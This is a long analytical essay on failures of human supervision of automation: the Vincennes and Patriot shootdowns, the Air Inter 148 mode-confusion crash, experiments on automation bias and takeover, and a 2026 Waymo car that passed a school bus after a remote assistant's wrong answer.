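Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the report and argued that the wrong identification was not critical. He reasoned that without it, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe is right that the military code was not the only reason for suspicion, since the airliner was heading towards the ship and did not answer its warnings. But the label made it harder for anyone to argue that the aircraft was civilian. One officer did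 call out "possible COMAIR" (a commercial aircraft). Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this, and the crew went on treating the contact as an F-14.

### What the timing supports

The reused number, 4474, also appeared too late to explain why Rogers first considered firing. At about 10:21, when the aircraft was 28 nautical miles away, the Vincennes told the task force commander that it intended to fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. The console displayed 4474 a minute later.

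The false descent is harder to explain. The strongest support for the track-number explanation is that two crew members recalled speeds of 445 and 450 knots, which were within 3 knots of the jet's speed but at least 60 knots faster than the airliner ever flew. None of the published opinions in Fogarty's report explains those figures. Another operator recalled an altitude of 12,000 feet, which also fits the jet; the airliner was at 8,400 feet at the time.

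However, even if the console displayed 4474 as late as 10:22:59, the jet's track would have disappeared by about 10:23:44. The captain began to hear reports of a descent around then, and they continued until the ship fired its missiles, so most of them cannot have come from someone reading the jet's current data. An earlier wrong answer could have convinced people that the aircraft was descending, but it could not have supplied new, lower altitudes.

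The order of events also weakens the track-number explanation. The airliner was approaching at a little over 6 nautical miles a minute, so it was 20 nautical miles away at about 10:22:45. Fogarty's timeline lists the five-second display before the airliner reached 22 nautical miles, which would put the display at least 20 seconds before the captain's question. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the report warns that its sequence may not be precise.

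Whoever looked up 4474 should have noticed other signs of a mistake. The display gave a range of 110 nautical miles and a bearing to the south-east, but the aircraft the crew were worried about was about 20 nautical miles to the north. HMS Manchester had reported the jet as friendly, and the display normally included an aircraft's identity. A hurried operator might have read out only the altitude and speed, but five seconds was long enough to read the range.

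Dotterway's statistical argument adds less than it seems to. She collected 18 recollections of altitude from 12 crew members and found only a moderate downward trend over time, with a correlation of −0.49 (at −1, the altitudes would fall along a straight line). She then removed the recollections that were close to the airliner's real position and two others that seemed out of place. The correlation strengthened to −0.84, and she concluded that the crew had been watching a second aircraft. But removing the accurate recollections leaves mainly those that describe a descent, so the same trend would appear if the crew had imagined the descent.

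The reused number could therefore have started or reinforced the belief that the aircraft was descending in the last minute and a half, but the evidence does not support treating it as the main cause of the shootdown.

### Stress, expectation and a shared voice circuit

Fogarty's report suggests that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. It uses the term *scenario fulfilment* for people's tendency to make evidence fit what they already expect. Its main example is the tactical information coordinator, who was convinced that the aircraft was an F-14. He gave the correct altitude at 15 nautical miles and then reported a descent, although his own display must have shown a climb.

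The crew had reasons to expect an attack. They were fighting Iranian gunboats, and a jammed gun had forced the ship into a 30-knot turn that threw books and equipment around the control room. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Of the 150 radio challenges that US ships in the region had issued to aircraft in the previous month, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners.

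Rogers rejected this explanation. Roberts quotes a Navy medical team's finding, from Rogers's book, that it was "highly implausible" for five or more people to misperceive the same data in the same way. That objection depends on each of them having read the altitude separately, but they were listening to the same voice circuits, and the coordinator repeated his reports at every opportunity, eventually shouting. Crowe noted that three others supported the coordinator's belief, but that it was unclear whether they had reached it independently. Their agreement, like that of two sensors that share a cause of error, may have added little evidence that the belief was correct.

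Scenario fulfilment also has a weakness, because it could explain almost any mistake that fits what a person expects. It is more convincing about why the crew wrongly believed the aircraft was descending than about where the first false figure came from.

### A number without a direction

The control room's four large screens displayed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its current altitude. To find the altitude, an operator had to select the aircraft and read a number on a small display at the console. A single reading of 11,000 feet did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so the operator had to remember the previous reading or wait for the next one.

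Fogarty's report also suggests that the error may have arisen because the coordinator called out only the range, which others took for altitude, or because he mixed up the two numbers on his display. The recorded figures make this quite plausible. At a range of 12 nautical miles, the airliner was at 12,370 feet, so "twelve" matched both the range and the altitude in thousands of feet. Over the next two miles, the range fell to 10 while the altitude rose to almost 13,000 feet. Anyone who heard "twelve, eleven, ten" as thousands of feet would have thought the aircraft was diving. As with the thruster figures for Mars Climate Orbiter, the numbers would have been correct but given without their unit. No recording exists to test this explanation either, but it fits the last half-minute better than the reused track number does.

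The crew could still check the altitude, although the display made this harder. Rogers relied on a senior air-defence officer, whose own display showed the correct altitude. The officer passed on the reports of a descent without looking at it, and later explained that he had "no reason to doubt" the people who made them. During a five-second check, the airliner would have come about half a nautical mile closer. In the rule that compares p × H with D, that is a small disadvantage to weigh against 290 lives, even for a captain who believed that an attack was seconds away.

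Senior officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled Rogers's decision to fire. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crist's view fits better with a passage in Fogarty's report, where Fogarty described altitude as one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. Fogarty also concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's combat system.

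The captain of the Sides, David Carlson, reached the right conclusion with a less advanced ship. He saw that the aircraft was climbing and gave off no radar signals typical of a fighter. The aircraft also did not react when his ship pointed a missile radar at it, which a military pilot would probably have noticed. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* also describes Carlson as recognising that track 4131 had not behaved like a combat aircraft. According to Cox, Carlson did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information.

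Fogarty recommended an option to display altitude on the large screens and a way to make the transponder unit follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe suggested displaying the word "ascending" or "descending" next to each track. These changes address the altitude and transponder errors, but none would warn an operator that a track number had changed.

### Patriot batteries in 2003 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

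The Vincennes's crew disregarded correct data from their own system. In the 2003 Iraq war, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles instead trusted incorrect data from theirs. In March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both men aboard. Britain's board of inquiry found that the Patriot software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria were broad enough to cover many such missiles used worldwide, and the Tornado's flight path met them.

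The identification data did not correct the error. The battery queried the Tornado's transponder and got no reply, probably because the transponder had failed. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of query. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained mostly to recognise threats, with little training in spotting false alarms.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the transponder queries had worked poorly and that the Army had trained operators to trust largely automatic software. The board wanted operators to have more control. The operators' behaviour resembles *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other available evidence,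 which researchers have also studied in laboratory experiments.

The airliner might have been saved if operators had trusted the recorded altitude more, and the Tornado might have been saved if they had doubted the missile classification more. Telling operators to trust their system more, or less, would therefore not prevent both kinds of accident. They need a quick way to check a particular reading or classification against a source that does not share its errors.

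On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the US carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, found that the cruiser's crew had mistaken friendly aircraft for incoming missiles. It described problems with the systems for identifying friendly aircraft and sharing tracks, but still concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to the captain.

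The investigation put less emphasis on misplaced trust in software than the Patriot review had. The contributing causes it named included too little training with the rest of the carrier's group and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a decision looks wrong. One officer on the Vincennes did suggest that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody then checked its altitude.

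## Air Inter Flight 148, 1992, and experiments on people who supervise automation

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The aircraft was descending on autopilot at 3,300 feet per minute, more than three times the rate the approach required. The captain had probably dialled "33" on the autopilot's control panel because the approach called for a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

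This may have been *mode confusion*, in which an operator believes the machine is in one operating mode when it is in another. The pilots then missed almost a minute of signs that something was wrong. Experiments with pilots, students and drivers help explain how people who supervise automation can overlook such signs.

### Two meanings of "33"

The main source on the crash is the French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). The A320's autopilot could control a descent in two modes: flight path angle, where the pilot chose a slope in degrees, and vertical speed, where the pilot chose a rate in feet per minute. A button switched between the modes, but they shared one knob for setting the value and one window for displaying it.

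An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared in the window as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33", according to *Airbus A320-111*, a page on the crash by the US aviation regulator, the FAA. Letters beside the number identified the mode, but they were a third the size of the digits.

The aircraft's speed over the ground was about 170 knots, or 17,200 feet per minute. The descent rate for a given angle is

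descent rate = ground speed × tan(descent angle).

At 3.3 degrees, the descent rate is 17,200 × 0.0577, or about 990 feet per minute. Descending at 3,300 feet per minute at the same speed gives an angle of about 10.9 degrees, which is consistent with the roughly 11 degrees at which the aircraft hit the mountain. The commission gave the correct rate as about 800 feet per minute, which would correspond to a ground speed of about 137 knots.

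The knob was also much more sensitive in one mode than in the other. One click changed the command by 100 feet per minute in one mode and by 0.1 degrees in the other, which at 170 knots is only about 30 feet per minute.

### What the captain may have believed

The crew had planned a different approach but changed their minds when the controller warned of a delay. The controller then gave them compass headings to shorten the route. The autopilot paired heading control with vertical speed mode, so a pilot following headings had to switch modes before entering a descent angle. Air Inter's procedure was to switch before the last turn. The captain may have put off switching to follow the controller's instructions more easily, and then forgotten.

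The flight recorders did not store the mode, so the investigators simulated the descent in both vertical speed mode and flight path angle mode. In flight path angle mode, even the steepest angle the pilot could select, 9.9 degrees, produced a descent of only about 3,050 feet per minute. The recordings also showed the autopilot starting to ease out of its nose-down movement at about 2,250 feet per minute, which matched the simulation of vertical speed mode. In flight path angle mode, it would have started at about 1,965 feet per minute. The commission concluded that vertical speed mode was almost certainly active, but this did not show what the captain believed.

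| Explanation | Commission's rating |
|---|---|
| the captain thought flight path angle mode was active, having forgotten to switch or pressed the wrong button | quite probable |
| the captain knew that vertical speed mode was active, but dialled the remembered "33" without checking what it meant | quite probable |
| the mode button failed, or the equipment corrupted the selected value | not very probable |

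Pressing the wrong button was a plausible mistake because an identical button, for displaying altitude in metres, was right next to the knob. Only the first explanation is mode confusion. The FAA page calls that explanation "highly probable", which overstates the report, whose writers could not identify any scenario "with any certainty".

The commission had good reason to consider human error more likely than a malfunction. Incident reports suggested that about once every 100,000 flying hours, an A320 crew made this kind of mode error and took some time to notice it. A320s had flown 1.4 million hours by the end of 1992, so about 14 such errors would be expected. The investigators knew of only one control unit that had passed corrupted values to the autopilot over the same period. Although both figures depend on what crews reported, the difference between them is large.

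Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, describe two earlier cases in which crews recovered. On an approach to Gatwick in 1988, a ground proximity warning alerted the pilot. Near San Diego in 1990, the crew descended well below their permitted altitude before they noticed the error.

### The last minute

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
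| 58 | the captain starts the descent |
| 44 | the descent rate passes 1,000 feet per minute |
| about 40 | the vertical speed display turns amber |
| 32 | the aircraft drops below the correct descent path |
| 28 | the captain extends the airbrakes because the aircraft is speeding up |
| 18 | the aircraft is about 550 feet below the minimum height for its position |
| 16 | the captain remarks that they must watch the descent; the co-pilot reports that they are lined up with the runway |
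| 1 | an automatic voice calls out "two hundred" feet |

The pilots had turned too tightly and were preoccupied with lining up with the runway. They were also new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours on it, and had never flown together before that day.

Several displays showed the information the pilots needed, but in forms that were easy to miss. The vertical speed pointer stopped moving at 2,000 feet per minute. Beyond that, only a two-digit number and the amber colour showed how serious the problem was. The flight director's guidance bars were centred because the autopilot was following the command exactly, which was reassuring to a pilot who did not know the command was wrong.

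The captain noticed the rising speed and extended the airbrakes, but apparently did not ask why the aircraft was accelerating in a routine descent. The Commission of Investigation thought this might be a sign of overload, but more probably of almost total confidence in the autopilot.

A ground proximity warning system would have given the crew a better chance. In the commission's simulation, the first useful alarm came 18 seconds before impact. Pilots took 5 to 6 seconds to react to such an alarm and another 5 to 7 to stop the descent, which would have left at least 5 seconds. Air Inter had tested early versions of the system in the 1970s and rejected them because of false alarms. French rules did not require the system.

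Airbus changed the window to display vertical speed in full, as "-3300". This helps under either of the two leading explanations, because a pilot who has 3.3 degrees in mind is much more likely to notice four digits than a missing decimal point. In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, the commission also asked for the selected value to appear on each pilot's main flight display, where pilots were already supposed to check other commands. A court later acquitted Airbus's former chief engineer, Bernard Ziegler, of charges over the aircraft's design, according to Flight International.

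### Twelve pilots and the same error

Johnson and Pritchett recreated the error in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Twelve airline pilots flew a series of approaches in poor visibility and told an experimenter, who played the co-pilot, which autopilot settings to enter. On the fourth approach, the experimenter secretly chose vertical speed mode, so a planned descent of 3.2 degrees became a descent of 3,200 feet per minute.

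One pilot noticed immediately and asked for the correct mode. Another took over after losing about 1,500 feet, which was still safe. Six acted only when they were about 500 feet above the ground, too late to be sure of avoiding it, and four flew into it. Ten of the twelve pilots (83%) acted too late or not at all, but with so small a group, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 98%.

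All twelve noticed the high descent rate and found it worrying. Some asked for airbrakes or a slightly shallower angle, much as the Air Inter captain had responded to the rising speed without finding its cause. Others hesitated because they thought the descent might be normal for the mode they had requested. Only two noticed the letters identifying the mode, and only after they had taken control. Most of the late reactions came just after a height reading appeared on the display at 500 feet. That reading seems to have worked as an alert, but too late to help.

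The experiment probably exaggerates how often a trained A320 crew would miss the error. None of the pilots had flown an A320, and they had no real co-pilot to help them. The researchers had also misled them about the study's purpose, which drew their attention to the view outside. The experiment still shows that the Strasbourg crew's failure was not unique to two pilots who communicated badly.

### Knowing what a mode will do

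At about the same time, Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University tested what pilots understood about their autopilots. Twenty airline pilots each flew a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in such automated cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training. During the flight, the researchers gave the pilots tasks and simulated failures, and asked them what the automation would do next.

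Most pilots managed routine tasks such as changing the route. They did much worse on questions about less common situations.

| Task | Pilots who succeeded, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| explain how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 4 |
| predict both main mode indications during take-off | 5 |
| recall the height at which the go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
| name all three ways to leave approach mode | 3 |

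In the first task, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again below 64 knots if the pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. Sixteen pilots did not disconnect it, although three of them realised their mistake when the researchers asked about it.

The researchers also cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and the symbols that depended on it vanished from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Removing a symbol is a poor way to alert someone, because people rarely notice that something has disappeared unless they are checking for it.

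These results measure knowledge more than behaviour. A pilot who forgets a step when describing a procedure might still remember it when the levers start to move. But the researchers told the pilots not to hurry, and a real take-off leaves no time to work out what the automation is doing.

### Following a machine's advice

The Patriot crews who trusted their software in 2003 may have shown automation bias. In a 1999 laboratory experiment that measured this bias, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task with gauges to monitor. The gauges were always reliable, but some students also had a computer aid that was only usually right.

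When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid on the same events. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

A fallible aid can still improve people's overall performance. Suppose they respond correctly to 99% of the events the aid reports (an invented figure) and catch 59% of those it misses. They then do worse overall than people without an aid only if the aid misses more than 1 event in 20. But the remaining errors are concentrated in the cases where the machine is wrong, which the human supervisor is there to catch.

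In a simulator study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had found that airline pilots made errors similar to the students'. Some of the pilots also remembered seeing evidence that supported the machine's advice when no such evidence had appeared. Such memories are a reason to treat operators' reports after an accident with caution, including the altitudes that the crew of the USS Vincennes recalled.

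Some obvious remedies have had disappointing results. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues reported that two people working together were just as likely as one to miss events that the aid did not report and to follow its wrong advice. Training people about automation bias made them follow wrong advice less often, but did not help them notice events the aid had missed.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that people were more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation when it came with an explanation, whether or not the recommendation was correct. The explanations did not improve the combined accuracy of the people and the system. Explanations help people catch errors only if the explanations for wrong recommendations tend to be visibly worse than those for correct ones.

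### Taking over after only watching

People can also lose track of a situation because they have had nothing to do. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a car navigation task. A program helped participants make decisions, at levels ranging from advice to full automation. It then failed, and they had to decide alone.

Participants took longer to decide after the program had been doing the work. They knew the basic facts about as well as people who had worked manually, but understood less of what those facts meant. The loss of understanding was smaller when they had kept more of the decision for themselves. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on a problem to passively watching.

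This differs from looking away, as the operator did in Tempe. A camera that tracks a person's gaze can detect someone watching a phone, but not someone who is looking at the road and has stopped thinking about it. *What Were They Thinking* (Werfelman, 2014) describes a study which found that pilots' minds tend to wander when flights go smoothly.

Showing people how confident the machine is may help. In 2013, Tove Helldin and colleagues put 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated automated car in snow. One group saw a display of the car's uncertainty about its ability to drive. On average, they took control faster when necessary, although they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less than the other group did. Such a display works only if the machine's estimate of its uncertainty is realistic. It would not have helped at Strasbourg, where the autopilot was correctly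 carrying out the wrong command.

### Drivers in the car and operators far away

Much of the recent research on regaining control concerns drivers inside the car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of such experiments, found that drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to take over, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers generally took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when doing mentally demanding side tasks.

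These times are a poor guide to how quickly a remote operator can understand a scene. A driver in the car has felt it move and may have glimpsed the traffic a moment earlier, while a remote operator may be seeing the street for the first time, through cameras and after a connection delay. A driver can also grab the wheel in a second without understanding what is wrong, but a remote assistant has to know what a question refers to before answering it.

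*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) tested a screen design for remote assistance. Participants clicked through photographs of a car's 50-metre trip along an American street and then rated how usable the design was. To move the car forward, they had to click on the road, and clicking anywhere else brought up an error message. This is a reasonable way to test whether a screen is confusing, but not whether people give unsafe answers, because the prototype rejected wrong clicks. Remote assistants have no such protection when their wrong answers go straight to a car, as happened to Waymo in Austin in 2026.

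*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real working conditions. In the study, 23 people directed automated vehicles past road works, with up to four vehicles requesting help at once. Each participant tried three methods: planning the vehicle's path, guiding its trajectory and setting waypoints for it to follow. An operator handling several requests at once could apply the right answer to the wrong car when switching between similar streams.

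A study of this size is suitable for comparing how easy different methods are to use, but serious mistakes may be too rare for it to measure. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 23 people each answer 40 requests and that operators dangerously misread 1 request in 1,000. The chance that the study contains no such error at all is

0.999⁹²⁰ ≈ 40%.

A new screen that halved the error rate would be almost impossible to distinguish from the old one. But a fleet that sends 10 requests a minute, as in the earlier example of the San Francisco blackout, would have about 14 dangerous misreadings a day with the old screen and 7 with the new one. To measure the real rate, someone would have to record operators' answers at work and check them against what was on the road.

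### How far simulator results carry over

Simulators let researchers give many people exactly the same emergency and change one thing at a time, and a pilot can crash in one without being hurt. They are therefore good for testing whether a design can mislead people, and fairly good for finding which of two designs misleads them less. They are much worse for predicting how often people will make a mistake at work.

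One reason is that emergencies come far too often in experiments. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) reports an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which each participant had to take over nine times. Each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, a rate of about 80 requests per hour of automated driving. The researchers varied the interval so that participants could not predict exactly when a request would come, but after the first few, participants must have known that another was less than a minute away. By contrast, the Uber operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times before the night of the crash. The Delft experiment also gave participants a memory task, which kept them busy but could not reproduce hours of boredom.

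If a car contacts remote assistants only when it needs an answer, they spend less time passively watching, but they may approve hundreds of sensible proposals before a dangerous one appears. The experiments on automation bias are probably more relevant to them than those on taking back the steering wheel.

Participants in simulator studies also differ from professional operators. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), also from Delft, recruited licensed drivers through emails, LinkedIn and flyers, and excluded anyone who needed glasses to drive. Professional operators have more training, but they also work long shifts and may have got used to a system that is nearly always right. Simulator participants may be careless because they can't be hurt or lose their jobs, but knowing that researchers are watching may also make them more careful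 than usual. Because these differences affect error rates in opposite directions, no simple correction can turn a simulator's error rate into a real one.

During the A320's certification, test crews flew 50 real flights and 20 simulated ones under heavy workloads, and observers recorded 97 errors. According to the Commission of Investigation, none of them exposed a problem with how pilots understood the autopilot's modes. Seventy flights were unlikely to reveal the Strasbourg error if crews made it, and failed to catch it quickly, only about once in 100,000 hours. Johnson and Pritchett introduced the error themselves instead of waiting for pilots to make it, so they needed only twelve pilots to show how hard it was to catch.

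## Waymo in Austin, 2026: a remote assistant's wrong answer

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash. If the assistant misunderstood the question or the picture, this was operator misreading, but nobody has published the reason for the answer.

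The main source is the NTSB's preliminary account from March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The agency has not determined a probable cause, despite the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The newer federal findings address whether Waymo's earlier software repair worked and don't explain the assistant's answer.

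### Six vehicles pass a stopped bus

East Oltorf Street has two lanes in each direction and a left-turn lane for eastbound traffic, with no barrier between the two directions. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, the westbound bus had stopped in the right-hand lane. Its red lights were flashing, and two stop arms, which are swing-out stop signs, were extended from the driver's side. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for these signals and remain stopped. The Waymo car was approaching from the opposite direction with nobody on board.

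| Event, in the order the NTSB gives | Vehicles that had passed the bus |
|---|---|
| the Waymo car stops in the left eastbound through-lane | 0 |
| three cars pass in the westbound lane next to the bus | 3 |
| the Waymo car sends its question | 3 |
| another car passes in the eastbound lane to the Waymo car's right | 4 |
| the assistant answers "No" | 4 |
| the Waymo car sets off and passes the bus | 5 |
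| the car behind it does the same | 6 |

The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, so it initially did better than the human drivers who went past. Without the assistant's answer, it might have waited until the arms folded in. The NTSB gives no times for the events, so it is unclear how long the assistant took to reply.

### What the assistant could see

The NTSB has not described the assistant's screen, so it is unknown which cameras the assistant could use, whether they supplied live video or a still image, and how clearly the lights and stop arms appeared. The bus had several outside cameras, but their footage can only show what the vehicles did.

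The car's position gives some idea of the view. According to the NTSB, it was facing the bus from the opposite side of the road, although International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) puts it behind the bus. The stop arms extended towards the car across two lanes, the left westbound lane and the turn lane. Cars passing in the westbound lane could have briefly hidden the arms, or a still image could have caught the flashing lights between flashes. Either could explain the "No", but no published evidence supports either.

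Senator Edward Markey, whose staff questioned robotaxi companies about remote assistance in 2026, raised two other possibilities: the assistant may have received outdated images because of a slow connection, or may not have had a US driver's licence. Neither seems likely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres. At that speed, sending a picture and receiving an answer adds only about 0.3 seconds to the assistant's thinking time, and the stop arms were out for much longer than that. But a median does not rule out a long delay on one connection. Waymo requires all its assistants to have a driver's licence, and those who may hold a foreign one work overseas.

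Forty days before the incident, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how the car or a remote assistant decided whether the car could proceed past a stopped school bus. It also requested video of any remote assistance in earlier incidents and documents on how Waymo changes the assistants' interface. The same information about the 12 January incident would probably answer most of the remaining questions.

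### One answer to two questions

The question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. "No" is correct if either condition is false, so the answer does not show which part the assistant was rejecting. The assistant could also answer "No" by mistake in several ways.

| What the assistant may have meant by "No" | What the answer establishes about the bus |
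|---|---|
| this is not a school bus | its signals don't matter |
| this is a school bus, but its signals are off | the car may pass with care |
| I can't see any active signals | very little |
| the vehicle I think you mean is not a school bus | nothing |
| the traffic lights or turn signals are not active | nothing |

The NTSB has not said whether the interface had an "I can't tell" option. If it offered only "Yes" and "No", an assistant with a poor view had no good way to answer. The assistant may also have understood everything and pressed the wrong button, which would be an interface fault but not operator misreading.

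The question also left out what the car would do with the answer. An assistant who sees "May I drive past this bus?" is more likely to think of children crossing, but would then have to judge whether passing is legal and safe, and may have only a partial view. A narrower factual question, such as "Are the bus's stop arms out?", would be harder to misunderstand and would leave the driving decision to the car.

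### Whether the other cars mattered

Four cars had passed the bus by the time the assistant answered. Someone who saw them pass might reasonably have concluded that the bus's signals were off.

As an invented example, suppose that 1 driver in 4 would pass a bus with active signals on this road, and that almost every driver would pass if the signals were off. If the drivers decided independently, four passing in a row would be 256 times as likely with the signals off (4⁴ = 256), which would be strong evidence that they were off. But drivers copy one another. If the other three just followed the first, all four passing would be only 4 times as likely with the signals off, the same as for a single car.

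It is unknown whether the assistant saw any of these cars or took them into account, or whether Waymo's software treated them as evidence. The driver behind the Waymo car may in turn have taken its departure as a sign that it was all right to go.

### How much a "No" should change

A machine that asks a person for help should combine the answer with what it already knows. Suppose the car's software estimates a 90% probability that the signals are active, and assistants give the wrong answer 5% of the time whether the signals are on or off. In 1,000 such cases, the answers would look like this:

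| | Assistant answers "Yes" | Assistant answers "No" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| signals active | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| signals off | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The car gets 140 "No" answers, and 45 of them are wrong. The probability that the signals are active after a "No" is therefore

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32.

When an assistant who is right 95% of the time answers "No", the car can still have almost a one in three chance of passing a bus illegally. This is because the signals are on in most of these cases, so there are many more opportunities for a wrong "No" than for a right one.

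Suppose that passing a bus with active signals has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring a child. Let H be 50,000 units, as for the delivery robot, and let D be 1 unit for a wait of about a minute. After the "No", the probability of active signals is 0.32, so p is 0.32 × 1/1,000 and p × H is 16. Under the rule, the car should stay where it is because p × H is greater than D. If the software treats the answer as final, it sets the probability of active signals to zero, so p × H is also zero and the car goes.

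With these figures, the car should pass only if the probability of active signals is below 2%. Whether one "No" lowers it that far depends on the car's estimate beforehand.

| Car's own estimate that signals are active | p × H before asking | Estimate after one "No" | p × H after one "No" | Best action after a "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 32% | 16 | wait |
| 50% | 25 | 5% | 2.5 | wait |
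| 20% | 10 | 1.3% | 0.6 | go |
| 10% | 5 | 0.6% | 0.3 | go |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.03 | go, even without asking |

Asking one assistant is useful only if the car's own estimate is between 2% and about 28%. Below 2%, the car can go without asking. Above about 28%, neither answer would justify going, so the car might as well wait and keep watching the bus. If the car's estimate were 90%, a single "No" would justify going only if assistants were wrong less than about once in 440 answers.

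A second "No" from another assistant would reduce the 32% to 2.4%, which is still slightly too high. That figure assumes the two assistants' errors are independent. If both see the same blurred picture and the same ambiguous question, the second answer reduces the 32% by much less. The car and the assistant may also err for the same reason, since the assistant sees the street through the car's cameras.

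The car's 90% estimate could be wrong too. If its software gave that figure for every large yellow vehicle, including buses parked with their lights off, a person's answer would deserve more weight than in this example. Waymo has not published the actual car's estimate or how often assistants answer such questions wrongly, so the example can't show what the car in Austin should have done.

The harm from waiting also changes with time. A school bus usually moves on soon, which ends the problem without anyone's help. If the bus had broken down with its lights on and the car had blocked the street for half an hour, D might have grown to 30 units. With the other figures unchanged, the "No" would then be enough for the car to pass.

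### The recall and the district's other reports

The assistant's answer explains only one of many such incidents. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped school bus near children getting off, and drove past the bus's stop arm.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| mid-September 2025 | Waymo widely deploys a software release that contains the fault |
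| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates the affected cars |
| by 24 November | the Austin school district has counted 19 incidents |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | two more incidents in Austin |
| 25 March | another incident in Austin, which the NTSB is also investigating |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a new inquiry, into whether the repair worked |

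The recall concerned a different fault, which could occur without a remote assistant's involvement. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, its software includes features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road, even though the bus had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

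The repair prioritized staying stopped for an active school bus over keeping out of its way. Even if it worked as intended, it might not have prevented the incident on 12 January, in which the car stopped correctly and then received false information.

In an email published as *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the school district had requested. Waymo declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By mid-January the district had counted 24 illegal passes and had repeated its request, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

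A pause would have prevented Waymo's cars from passing buses at those times, but some of their passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers, and Education Week (2026) mentions security videos of human drivers passing buses alongside automated cars. CBS News reports that Waymo answered questions about the buses by citing its overall record, including twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That record supports keeping the service running in general, but a better comparison here would be what share of the stopped buses they meet Waymo's cars and human drivers each pass. NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped buses its cars had encountered.

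NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 that covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. It also mentions six violations in Atlanta and a case in Austin where a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

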